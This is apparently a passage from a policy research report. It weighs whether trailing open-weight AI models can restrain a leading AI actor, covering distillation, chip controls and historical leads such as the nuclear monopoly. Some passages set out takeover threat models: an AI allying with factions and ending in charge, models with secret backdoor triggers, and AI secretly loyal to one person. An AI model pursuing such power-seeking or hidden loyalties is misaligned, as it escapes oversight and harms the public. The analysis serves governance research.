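But the reasoning behind the delay could justify a much longer one. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. If users can remove the safeguards, spending two weeks strengthening them achieves little, and a developer that takes the danger seriously may decide not to release its next model at all.

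To check a leader with excellent hacking AI, for example by helping to defend a hospital against it, an open model has to be good at finding software flaws itself, and that ability gives its developer a reason to keep the model private. The developer could avoid some of the danger by giving access only to trusted defenders, but those defenders would again depend on a company that could refuse them.

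### When giving models away stops paying

Once the weights are public, any cloud company can sell access to a model that someone else paid to train, but developers still release models because they expect to gain in other ways. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own chips, so the model could spread much further than Moonshot's servers allowed.

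Tencent hopes to earn money from its cloud and from services connected to its messaging app WeChat. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on. Chinese developers also sell access to their models, often very cheaply. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 costs a third as much as Anthropic's Fable 5. But it isn't clear that these businesses can pay for ever larger training runs. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) cites the analyst Wei Sun, who thinks open models may bring customers to a company's cloud and hardware but calls lasting revenue from them uncertain. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence said Z.ai was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing".

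Meta shows how quickly a company can change its policy on open models. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, and Meta's Llama models were then among the best open ones. In April 2026, Meta replaced them with Muse Spark, whose weights it kept private. By then it was saying that it would eventually offer open versions of its new models, and in August it released the open Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times. An institution that had planned around Llama would have had to guess each time what Meta would do next.

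Alibaba has changed course even faster. It had always kept its largest models, the Max series, behind its online service. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but three months later it launched a preview of Qwen4-Max with no announced plan to release the weights. OhmyNews reports that Alibaba didn't publish the new model's size or benchmark scores and offers it only through a monthly subscription. Alibaba's smaller open models remain useful, but they don't determine how far open models trail the frontier.

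Companies sometimes become more open. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's R1 came out, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Competition can thus push several developers towards openness at once, but it could also push them back if the most successful one closed its models. Alderson already sees a trend towards stricter licences and raises the possibility that China will merge its developers into one or two large laboratories, as it merged its train manufacturers. Far fewer companies would then be deciding whether to release open models.

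The cost makes Lambert doubt that large companies will keep paying for open models. A company can profit by giving away something that makes its main product more attractive, but he said on Interconnects that nobody has ever done this with something that costs a trillion dollars to make. Ball agreed that open models can't depend on companies' goodwill.

Ball joined OpenAI later in 2026. In July he warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", and he had already said in March that a world where AI models become a cheap commodity would be bleak. These warnings are compatible with his argument that open models are an insurance policy, because he seems to want open models to exist without taking over the market. But that would leave the developers of open models with a small share of the revenue and a product that is very expensive to keep improving.

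### Learning from the leader's models

Most open developers have much less computing power than the leading closed laboratories. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The article examines how developers with a tenth of the leader's computing power can stay close behind.

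Followers could invent better methods, but the richer laboratories also have excellent researchers and can afford to test more ideas. The leader can also copy followers' methods, especially if they publish them. Followers can copy the leader's methods too, but even one that understood a new closed model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own.

Distillation, or training on the answers of a stronger model, is more promising because it mainly helps the developer that is behind. Epoch AI thinks it can probably cut the computing power needed for broadly similar capabilities severalfold, but not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth of the data, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was probably distilled from GPT-5, and people preferred the larger model's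 answers only about 56% of the time. However, such small models do worse on tests of factual knowledge, so those votes may overstate their capabilities.

A rough calculation shows how many months this might be worth. If the leader has g times as much computing power as a follower, and the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year (3 to 10, in the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected), the follower can afford to match the leader's model after

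12 × log(g) / log(r) months.

With a tenfold gap, the wait is 12 to 25 months. If distillation reduces the computing power needed by a factor of four, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold and the wait to 5 to 10 months, close to the lags researchers have measured. Followers are also buying more chips, which would shorten both waits, but they don't learn about better algorithms immediately, which would lengthen them. Still, by this estimate, losing distillation could more than double the lag.

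The leader can prevent others from distilling its best model by refusing to sell access to it. Closed laboratories that still sell access to their models are already trying to block distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that appeared to be part of distillation campaigns, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

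Reuters' anonymous sources think the blocking works. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published by The Business Times, one source says better safeguards helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned for November. Another says Moonshot has found it harder to get data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and has turned to Google's and Meta's. If the second account is right, a single laboratory can't end distillation while its rivals still sell good models, though a government that took over all the American laboratories could.

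If the leader hid its best models, both Chinese and American open developers would lose the chance to learn from them. Closed laboratories forbid American developers from training competitors on GPT or Claude outputs, but Sequoia Capital describes an indirect route in which Chinese developers allegedly distil American closed models and American developers then legally learn from the Chinese open ones.

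### Access to chips

Distillation doesn't replace the large training run that produces a base model, and that run takes a lot of chips. Many Chinese developers rent chips in other countries because the United States restricts sales to China. On 19 November 2026, a new American rule extended the restrictions to computing power that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies, above a threshold of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

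Moonshot is especially exposed to restrictions on overseas computing power. One of Reuters' sources said that if Moonshot lost all of its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Suppose Moonshot's models are three months behind the frontier when they come out. With a release every six months, its lag would average six months and reach nine before each new release, while with one release a year it would average nine months and reach fifteen. Other developers would fill some of the gaps with their own releases, but many of them face the same restrictions.

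Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the safeguards against distillation to slow updates first, because updates depend mostly on post-training. The restrictions on computing power would matter more for new flagship models. Chan thinks the gap between Chinese and American models will widen in the near term.

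He also expects the restrictions to make Chinese developers less dependent on foreign chips over time. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, but its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Nvidia's Rubin chip can do roughly 17 to 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, according to specifications in Tom's Hardware. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

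Developers can also make smaller models more capable. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models with two to three trillion. If that is true, a chip shortage will delay open models less than Moonshot's forecast suggests.

Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to as many open developers as possible. Jensen Huang's resignation as its chief executive was short-lived, so he may be able to keep his promises about Hugging Face himself. But whoever runs Nvidia, it must obey the American export rules that restrict its chips.

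### What Washington and Beijing allow

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), exporting a language model's core technology, including its weights, could require a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or met a standard for world-leading capability. The Straits Times reports in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are large enough to qualify.

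The ministry says it doesn't want to stop open releases. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source projects would get automatic licences to proceed once registered. Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights after the announcement, and the Communist Party's newspaper celebrated the release.

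But the ministry would still have to grant an automatic licence, and it could later decide not to. Although the rules are still a draft, companies already have to register before they license the listed technologies abroad, but the exemptions for open source aren't in force yet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for requiring registration at the draft stage. Reuters has also reported that Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including some unreleased ones.

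American measures have so far mainly targeted Chinese companies, not open models in general. The Department of Homeland Security has restricted federal civilian purchases of DeepSeek's models. It is unclear whether the order also covers models that other companies trained with DeepSeek's help, which could include Nvidia's. In August, the Trump administration also appeared to be considering rules for open models themselves.

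The companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in July want the government to avoid such rules. They concede that a developer loses control of a model after releasing it and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need comparable models and that the government should act against specific harms. They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, while accepting legal action against companies that unlawfully copy closed models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that banning Chinese models would make American developers less innovative, and argues that tariffs on Chinese electric cars have done much the same to American carmakers.

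An American replacement for Kimi or GLM wouldn't answer Papadatos's objection to openly releasing dangerous capabilities, which applies to any country's models.

### Why the United States might not tolerate a close follower

On 80,000 Hours, the host Tom Reed suggested that countries such as Britain and Japan could build an open model that stays a few months behind the frontier and present it to Washington as a friendly alternative to Chinese models. His guest Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted that Washington would welcome it.

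If the follower were reliably four months behind, the United States would know that it had only four months to prepare its defences before any dangerous capability its laboratories developed reached every terrorist and hostile government. The laboratories would also have only four months to sell each new capability before a free model undercut them, and their high valuations depend on selling exclusive access to the best models.

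These objections also fairly describe how the check is supposed to work. Defenders want a reliable follower because it limits how long the leader can have a capability to itself. A leader with honest intentions may have good reasons to dislike that, and one planning to seize power would dislike it even more. Both could give the same explanation in public.

American companies' interests are divided, however. Nvidia and the cloud companies profit when more people run open models, and even OpenAI and Google signed the July letter. Their support makes a ban less likely. But signing a letter commits a company to little, and Washington can slow a follower down without a ban, as the rule on foreign data centres shows.

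Leicht also questions whether a follower can stay close. If it works independently, it has to spend almost as much as the leader to end up with a worse model. If it saves money by studying and distilling the leader's models, it depends on the leader continuing to sell them, and he isn't sure that will last. He thinks a realistic lag might be closer to twelve months than four. He also argues that if the danger is that the leader turns a short period of exclusive access into a growing advantage, a follower doesn't solve the problem and other countries need their own frontier model.

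That last point is a good objection to relying on a follower in a contest of strategy or weapons, but it doesn't apply to fixed tasks such as keeping hospitals running.

### When the leader governs the developers

In late 2026, the best closed models are American and most of the best open ones are Chinese. This is close to the most favourable arrangement for the claim that open models can check the leading AI actor. An American president or laboratory trying to seize power couldn't simply order Moonshot or DeepSeek to stop publishing models, and Beijing would probably have a reason to let them continue, since good open models would weaken an American rival.

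Even so, the leader could restrict the chips and closed models that Chinese developers rely on, or make it illegal for Americans to use Chinese models. American opponents of the president would then need the Chinese government's continued permission to get better AI, and they would be relying on a model whose training they couldn't inspect. Someone could train a model to behave normally until it sees a secret trigger, and users can't prove from the weights that no such trigger exists. Sequoia Capital, which raises this problem, doesn't claim that any Chinese model has such a trigger, but a president could use the suspicion to discredit opponents who relied on Chinese models.

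The check would be much weaker if the Chinese state were the leading AI actor. The state could order its companies to stop releasing models while it kept using their latest work in secret. People in other countries would still have American models, both open and closed. Chinese citizens would have the models they had already downloaded, but being caught using them against the government would be dangerous.

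The two governments might also both decide to stop open releases, even if they don't trust each other. China's Ministry of Commerce justifies its proposed controls partly by the risk that non-state groups could use AI to attack critical systems, and Leicht expects Washington to worry about the same groups. If both governments stopped releases, the lag behind the frontier would grow by a month each month for everyone except users of the few open models from elsewhere.

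### More developers and public money

Having more developers of open models makes it less likely that all of them will stop releasing, but it helps less if one government can stop several at once. Suppose six companies each have a 50% chance of ceasing to release models within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six stop is less than 2%. If four of them are in one country, and its government has a 20% chance of ordering them all to stop, the chance of losing all six rises to about 6%, and the chance of losing those four together is at least 20%. Adding a fifth company in that country would hardly reduce the chance of losing every developer, while adding one elsewhere would reduce it more.

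The growth of open models from Amazon, Reflection, Nvidia and Thinking Machines is therefore more valuable than their scores suggest. These models would be more valuable still if their training relied less on Chinese models, but that would cost more, at least at first. Sequoia Capital proposes that American closed laboratories sell approved companies the right to train on their models, perhaps after a delay. This would shift dependence from China to the leading AI actor, so it would offer little protection against a power grab.

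Donors, groups of companies or public funds could support developers that have no business reason to keep releasing open models. Lambert's employer, AI2, has a budget of around a hundred million dollars, and he joked that he would raise that much again mostly by befriending a billionaire. He also suggested a consortium of companies that want open models but can't afford to train one alone. Ball mentioned sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds, which together hold trillions of dollars. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks a global consortium is inevitable. Ball dislikes the idea and has always doubted it would happen, but he thought the American government's treatment of Anthropic had made it more likely.

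Some governments already pay for open models. The United Arab Emirates supports one group through its university system, and Switzerland has another. Lambert expects more governments to do this, because a country gains little influence from a second-rate closed model and may as well publish the weights. He doesn't expect these models to affect the frontier.

Reaching the frontier would cost far more. Leicht estimates that a coalition of countries would need about $500 billion over four years. He thinks the rich democracies could afford it together but doubts that any finance ministry would happily pay its share, because nobody has explained who would buy the model and because the United States might pressure the countries to stop. Even if distillation cut the cost to a quarter, it would still be $125 billion, more than a thousand times AI2's budget.

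A public laboratory could do useful work with far fewer resources by improving weights that other developers had published. Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same base as its previous model but put far more computing power into post-training, and it briefly had the best open model. It also published a detailed report and some of the practice environments it had used. If Chinese releases stopped, a laboratory in another country could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and try to repeat Xiaomi's method. Without a new base model, it would probably fall behind eventually, but while the improvements lasted, its users would fall further behind the frontier by less than a month each month.

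## Short technological leads in history

Several countries have had a weapon that their rivals couldn't match for months or years. Their behavior during those periods is some of the best evidence we have about how a leading AI actor might behave and whether opponents with older technology could restrain it. For each case, we can ask how long the lead lasted, what the leader tried to do with it, what restrained the leader, and whether the trailing side's own technology contributed.

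| Lead | How long it lasted | What the leader did | What restrained the leader | Part played by the trailing side's technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Just over 4 years | Deterred and bargained, but didn't attack | Few bombs, the Soviet army in Europe, reluctance to start a war | Large, through tanks and artillery |
| American hydrogen bomb | 9 months to 3 years | Deterred | Soviet atomic bombs, reluctance to start a war | Large |
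| HMS Dreadnought | Just under 3 years | Tried to stay ahead at sea | Limited aims, German shipbuilding | Moderate |
| Spanish steel, guns and horses | Centuries | Conquered two empires | Very little | Small, and too late |

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The Soviet Union, its main rival, tested its first on 29 August 1949. For the four years in between, only the United States had the most destructive weapon yet made.

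The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. It had no long-range missiles, so bombers from overseas bases would have had to fly past Soviet air defences. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs built their emergency war plan on that assumption.

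American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe if war broke out. Its tanks and artillery couldn't stop an atomic bomb, but they could take territory the United States badly wanted to defend. This gives some support to the idea that trailing technology can restrain a leader, because better American bombs didn't weaken the Soviet threat to Paris. However, that threat depended on a huge army in the middle of Europe, and a group of citizens with an open AI model has nothing like that.

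The United States tried to turn its nuclear lead into a lasting arrangement. In 1946, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed putting atomic energy under international control. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Moscow saw the plan as a way to obstruct its own nuclear programme while leaving the Americans a chance to keep their bombs. The Soviet Union refused. In 1948, Stalin cut the roads and railways to West Berlin, although he still had no bomb. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied the city by flying in food and coal, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly may have discouraged him from going further, but it didn't stop him from challenging the United States.

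### Whether the United States could have used its lead

If the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world but chose not to, the monopoly is evidence about American intentions and very little evidence about whether older technology can restrain a leader. Commenters in KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year, built more bombs while its rival was off balance, and ended up dominating the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might only have prompted it to take the rest of Europe.

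The size of the stockpile supports the second commenter's view for the early years, and the 1949 committee was still pessimistic when the stockpile was much larger. But by June 1950 the United States had nearly three hundred bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. If the monopoly had lasted a few more years, the military obstacles might have mattered much less.

Spies helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the American bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. Weapons and Warfare also credits the full description that American scientists published of their methods. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The first Soviet test came months, if not years, earlier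 than most American forecasts, so American leaders didn't know how little time they had left.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes air force thinkers who planned to win a nuclear war, not just deter one. They reasoned that since nobody had a complete defence against bombers, it made sense to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." In September 1950, the air force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

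"A Wasting Asset", an article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, traces this argument through the early 1950s. The American nuclear advantage would lose its value as the Soviet Union built more bombs, which gave the United States a reason to use it soon.

The United States therefore had an incentive to act before its lead expired, but it never did more than defend the status quo, partly because rearmament was slow. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, might have wanted a much tougher policy, but the rearmament the government ordered in late 1950 took two years to change the military balance. By then Truman was about to leave office. An AI leader could face the same delay if it has to build factories or weapons before it can make much use of its better model.

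American officials also had moral objections to starting a war, and they had to answer to voters and allies. Anyone attempting a power grab has presumably overcome such objections. The monopoly is therefore better evidence for the claim that a few powerful weapons aren't enough to dominate a large, well-armed country than for the claim that leaders will be cautious.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, but its length, like the lag of open models, depends on what counts as catching up. The United States set off its first hydrogen device, which was as big as a building and too large for any aircraft to carry, on 1 November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some hydrogen fusion but got most of its energy from splitting uranium, as an ordinary atomic bomb does. It didn't test a bomb with the more powerful two-stage design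 until November 1955. The lead was nine months if the 1953 bomb counts as catching up and three years if it doesn't.

In September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

By then the Soviet Union could hit back with older technology. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control* reports that by 1954 it had planes that could carry its bombs to America, and that nuclear weapons made Moscow confident it could deter an attack. The American device of 1952 was about 500 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but a Nagasaki-sized bomb could still destroy the centre of New York.

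That makes the hydrogen bomb the best historical example of absolute sufficiency. It worked as a deterrent because neither side could reliably shoot down every bomber. A weaker AI that tries to hack or outwit a stronger one may fail. Open models would therefore restrain a leader in this way only if they could do or protect something that a better AI couldn't easily block.

### HMS Dreadnought and the value of holding back

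HMS Dreadnought entered service with the British navy in December 1906. It had ten of the largest guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. Germany started no new battleships for about a year while it revised its designs, and its first comparable ship entered service in October 1909.

Britain wanted to remain the strongest naval power, not to conquer Germany. Some people in Britain talked of "Copenhagening" the German fleet, or attacking it in harbour before it became too strong, as the Royal Navy had done to neutral Denmark's fleet in 1807, but Britain never tried it. Germany's shipyards, steel and guns were already good enough to build the new type of ship once Germany knew it was worth building. Germany's existing technology therefore limited how long Britain's lead could last.

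Dreadnought also made Britain's own older battleships less valuable, and Britain had more of those than anyone else. Suppose a leader has 40 battleships and its rival has 20, and each can build four a year. If neither invents anything, the leader stays 20 ships ahead. If the leader invents a ship that makes all 60 old ones worthless, and the rival needs three years to copy it, the leader's advantage falls to 12 ships. The leader would need a five-year start to keep its advantage of 20.

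In *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*, Blanken (2017) argues from this kind of case that the American military could prevent dangerous rivals from rising by slowing down some of its own research. Leo Blanken, a political scientist, had earlier worked with the economist Jason Lepore on a formal model of when a leader should hold back a new weapon. Holding back makes most sense when the leader is far ahead with existing weapons and rivals can quickly copy the new one. It makes less sense if a rival is about to build the weapon anyway, which Britain had reason to worry about because the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships.

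The argument is weaker for AI. A navy has to build a ship to benefit from it, and it can't hide the ship. A laboratory can continue its research, train a better model and use it privately while everyone else believes the old one is its best.

### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor. A commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group offered these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, arguing that a few hundred men with better technology had defeated millions, and that it wasn't a fluke because it had happened twice.

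Other commenters pointed out that the Spaniards had a lot of help. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed many people, including the emperor. An earlier epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the Inca ruler before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Cortés also received several hundred Spanish reinforcements. Most importantly, tens of thousands of people from cities hostile to the Aztecs fought on his side, though most of them gained less from the victory than they had expected.

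Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI trying to take over the world could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge when the fighting stopped. The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas support his reply. Steel, guns and horses made a small group of Spaniards a very attractive ally, so they didn't need to defeat every Aztec and Inca soldier themselves. A leader with better AI might similarly need only enough of an advantage to attract supporters who expect it to win.

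But the Spaniards' lead was long. Their opponents had no steel weapons, guns or horses, and no chance to develop them during the war. By 1537 the Incas were using captured horses and weapons, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, but the Spaniards had already taken the centre of the empire by the time the Incas began to adapt. Because the Spaniards' opponents were centuries behind and got no warning, the conquests don't show that a lead of a few months would have been enough.

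### Races that nobody won outright

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of technology races between countries, such as those for nuclear weapons and space flight. KatjaGrace summarises the table as showing that the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead of the next country. The United States put its first satellite into orbit less than four months after the Soviet Union did in 1957, and its first person into space about three weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961. These leads are about as long as the lag of open models, and none let one country dominate the world.

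Christiano sees the same pattern in technology generally. A new invention usually spreads through the whole world, or at least through one side in a war, because its owner can earn more by selling it widely than by using it alone. Small groups then fall behind large ones that do more research. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to give a small group a decisive advantage has to explain why AI would be different.

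The record is less reassuring than it looks, because a table of races includes only technologies that at least two countries wanted and could afford. It leaves out cases where one country was so far ahead that nobody could compete, such as the Spanish conquests. The countries in the table were also among the richest in the world, with their own scientists, factories and armies, so they didn't depend on someone else to give them the next version of a technology.

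### How weaker sides have won

A more systematic study comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026) examines wars since 1939 in which the two sides had clearly different technology. The British Ministry of Defence wanted to know how its forces could cope if they had the worse equipment.

Their most useful idea here is the distinction between an advantage and overmatch. A side has an advantage if its equipment is better. It has overmatch if the gap is so large that it is practically certain to win a direct fight, even against a more skilful opponent. In their example, an American F-16V with suitable missiles is better than Russia's Su-35S fighter, but good Su-35S pilots could still threaten it. The same pilots would struggle even to detect the much more advanced F-22.

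In the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian planes outmatched Ukrainian ones because they could jam the Ukrainian planes' radar and hit them from further away. Ukraine's ground-based missiles were worse than Russia's, but they could still track and hit Russian planes. After recovering from the initial surprise, Ukrainian crews used these missiles to close the country's airspace. Ukraine couldn't match Russia in the air, but its missiles were good enough to stop Russia from using its best equipment freely.

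Chad's war with Libya in the 1980s is an even closer parallel to using a trailing AI model. Libya had bombers, heavy artillery and far more reconnaissance aircraft. Chad had light vehicles, anti-tank missiles and satellite pictures from the United States that were blurry and arrived late. But Libyan units moved slowly across a huge desert, so old pictures were accurate enough to plan an attack. In 1987 Chad won a series of major battles. Its information needed to be only as fresh as Libya's movements were slow, and Libya would have had to move faster to change that. (Chad also depended on foreign governments for the pictures and missiles, much as users of open models depend on whoever releases them.)

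Tollast and Watling find that weaker sides more often made up for worse technology with larger numbers and a willingness to take heavier losses. At Khe Sanh in Vietnam, American aircraft dropped almost 100,000 tons of bombs, and American guns fired at least five times as many shells as the North Vietnamese did. The North Vietnamese spread out, hid in dense vegetation and kept fighting, and the Americans eventually withdrew. In that part of the country, about five North Vietnamese soldiers died for every American marine.

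Other methods led to fewer deaths. During the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina's fighters were faster than Britain's Harriers, but the British fleet stayed so far east that Argentine pilots arrived nearly out of fuel. They often had to turn back without fighting, and Britain shot down 23 aircraft and lost no Harriers in air combat. Ukraine, which had almost no navy, used small unmanned boats to threaten Russian ships. Russia could build such boats too, but it had more to lose because it needed to keep its ships at sea to maintain a blockade.

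Technological leads also tend to lose some of their effect once opponents have seen them in use. Western air power was decisive against Iraq in 1991 but much less effective against Serbia a few years later, although the technology had barely changed. The Serbs knew what to expect and found simple ways to hide and protect their forces. A leader with secret AI could keep its opponents from preparing in this way until it was ready to act.

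These methods mostly depend on the stronger side not knowing where its opponents are or what they plan to do. Tollast and Watling warn that they become much harder to use against an enemy that can see everything and respond quickly. People resisting a leader whose AI can watch cameras and read messages on a huge scale might therefore find it harder to hide than people resisting a government whose advantage is better bombers.

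The study also does not measure how often weaker sides win. Tollast and Watling chose their examples to show how technology affects battles and what has helped the weaker side, and they describe the results as a framework for thinking, not definitive conclusions. They note elsewhere that overmatched defenders in modern city battles, such as Mosul, usually lost badly or were worn down.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

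The historical cases cover leads of months or years in a world that changed much more slowly than one with very advanced AI might. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to correct for this. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could still pull far enough ahead to take over the world, although many people thought such gradual progress would prevent this.

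He first claimed that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten every country of 1910 combined. Warships changed so quickly after 1850 that, in his view, one new ship could often have defeated all the older ones together. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be.

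He argued that a leading AI project could plausibly get that far ahead, since secrets wouldn't leak 10 or 100 times faster just because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still took four years longer to build its own. Companies can also survive for years on investors' money without selling their best ideas. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but a whole economy's secrets are harder to keep than one company's.

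The naval part of this argument is probably too strong. Germany still brought six older battleships to the Battle of Jutland in 1916, ten years after Dreadnought, which it would hardly have done if they were useless. And nobody has tested how a war would go between countries that are equal except for a 30-year gap in technology. Kokotajlo said that he was no historian and that he was arguing by analogy.

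A few months later, he found a more serious mistake. He had assumed that a project that started three years ahead could stay three years ahead as research sped up. But when everyone's research gets faster, a lead measured in years shrinks unless the leader keeps adding to its secret ideas.

Suppose the world produces 10 important ideas a year, and a country would need to be 30 years, or 300 ideas, ahead to conquer everyone else. A company that is three years ahead has 30 ideas that nobody else knows. If progress then becomes ten times faster, the world produces 100 ideas a year, and a three-year lead would be decisive. But rivals could discover the company's 30 ideas in less than four months, so it would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

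One reader asked Kokotajlo whether power depends on the number of secret ideas rather than the lead in years, and Kokotajlo thought it might. The choice of measure makes no difference in this example, because the company has a tenth of what it needs either way.

How much the lead shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each relies only on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind pushes both equally and provides 90% of the acceleration, the gap in seconds gets much smaller.

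Open models can learn from everyone else's research, including the leader's. This should shorten their lag as progress speeds up, but the effect weakens if the leader hides its models and methods.

Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but kept parts of it. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive if a project kept it, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start would probably keep it. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that the company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could take it over through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirtier methods. The historical cases don't test that possibility, because they are all contests between states or empires.

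### What earlier followers didn't have

None of the trailing sides had a free, working copy of technology as good as the leader's earlier version. The closest they had were stolen designs and captured machines. In 1944, several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union, and Soviet engineers took one apart to copy it. The first copy flew in 1947. Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb was even more valuable, but the Soviet Union still spent most of the four years it trailed building the industry to mine uranium, run reactors and produce plutonium.

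Someone who downloads an open model skips that stage. If working atomic bombs had spread with a six-month lag, the Soviet Union would have had them by January 1946, when the United States had only a handful. Few people would have recommended this, because every other country would have had the bomb just as soon. But the American monopoly would have been much too short to build hundreds of bombs, so open models could be a stronger check than the historical record suggests, at least for people who have the chips to run them.

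Because the Soviet Union did the work of building its atomic bomb itself, by 1949 it had scientists and factories that could go on to build a hydrogen bomb without waiting for an American design. A court or opposition party that downloads an open model can use it the same day, but still depends on someone else to train the next one.

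## Whether open models add anything to other checks on the leader

An institution that relies on open models is always some months behind the leader. Several other proposals would give the leader's opponents AI as good as the leader's, or at least let them see what the leader's AI can do. If these checks work, people may not need open models as well. Open models also carry dangers that the other checks mostly avoid.

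| Check | Who can switch it off | Does it close the capability gap? | How soon does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second or third developer of equal strength | Its managers or its government | Yes, while it keeps up | At once, if it is willing to help |
| Access to the leader's best models for courts, parties and staff | The leader, or a government that controls it | Mostly | At once, until someone cuts it off |
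| Copies of the leader's weights in several countries | Each host government, for its own copy | Yes at first, then less each month | As soon as a host runs its copy |
| Outside evaluators inside the laboratory | The laboratory | No, but they can reveal it | When they publish, perhaps after months |
| Trailing open models | Nobody for existing copies, developers and governments for new ones | No, but they limit it | At once for fixed tasks, after the lag for others |

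### Why Davidson wants two or three developers

Davidson argues for rival developers largely because an AI could be secretly loyal to one person. If only one laboratory can build the best AI, nobody else understands its methods well enough to check its models, and any AI the laboratory uses to check them might be loyal to the same person. Two laboratories of similar strength can examine each other's models. Forethought adds that an army could buy AI from both and have the two systems monitor each other.

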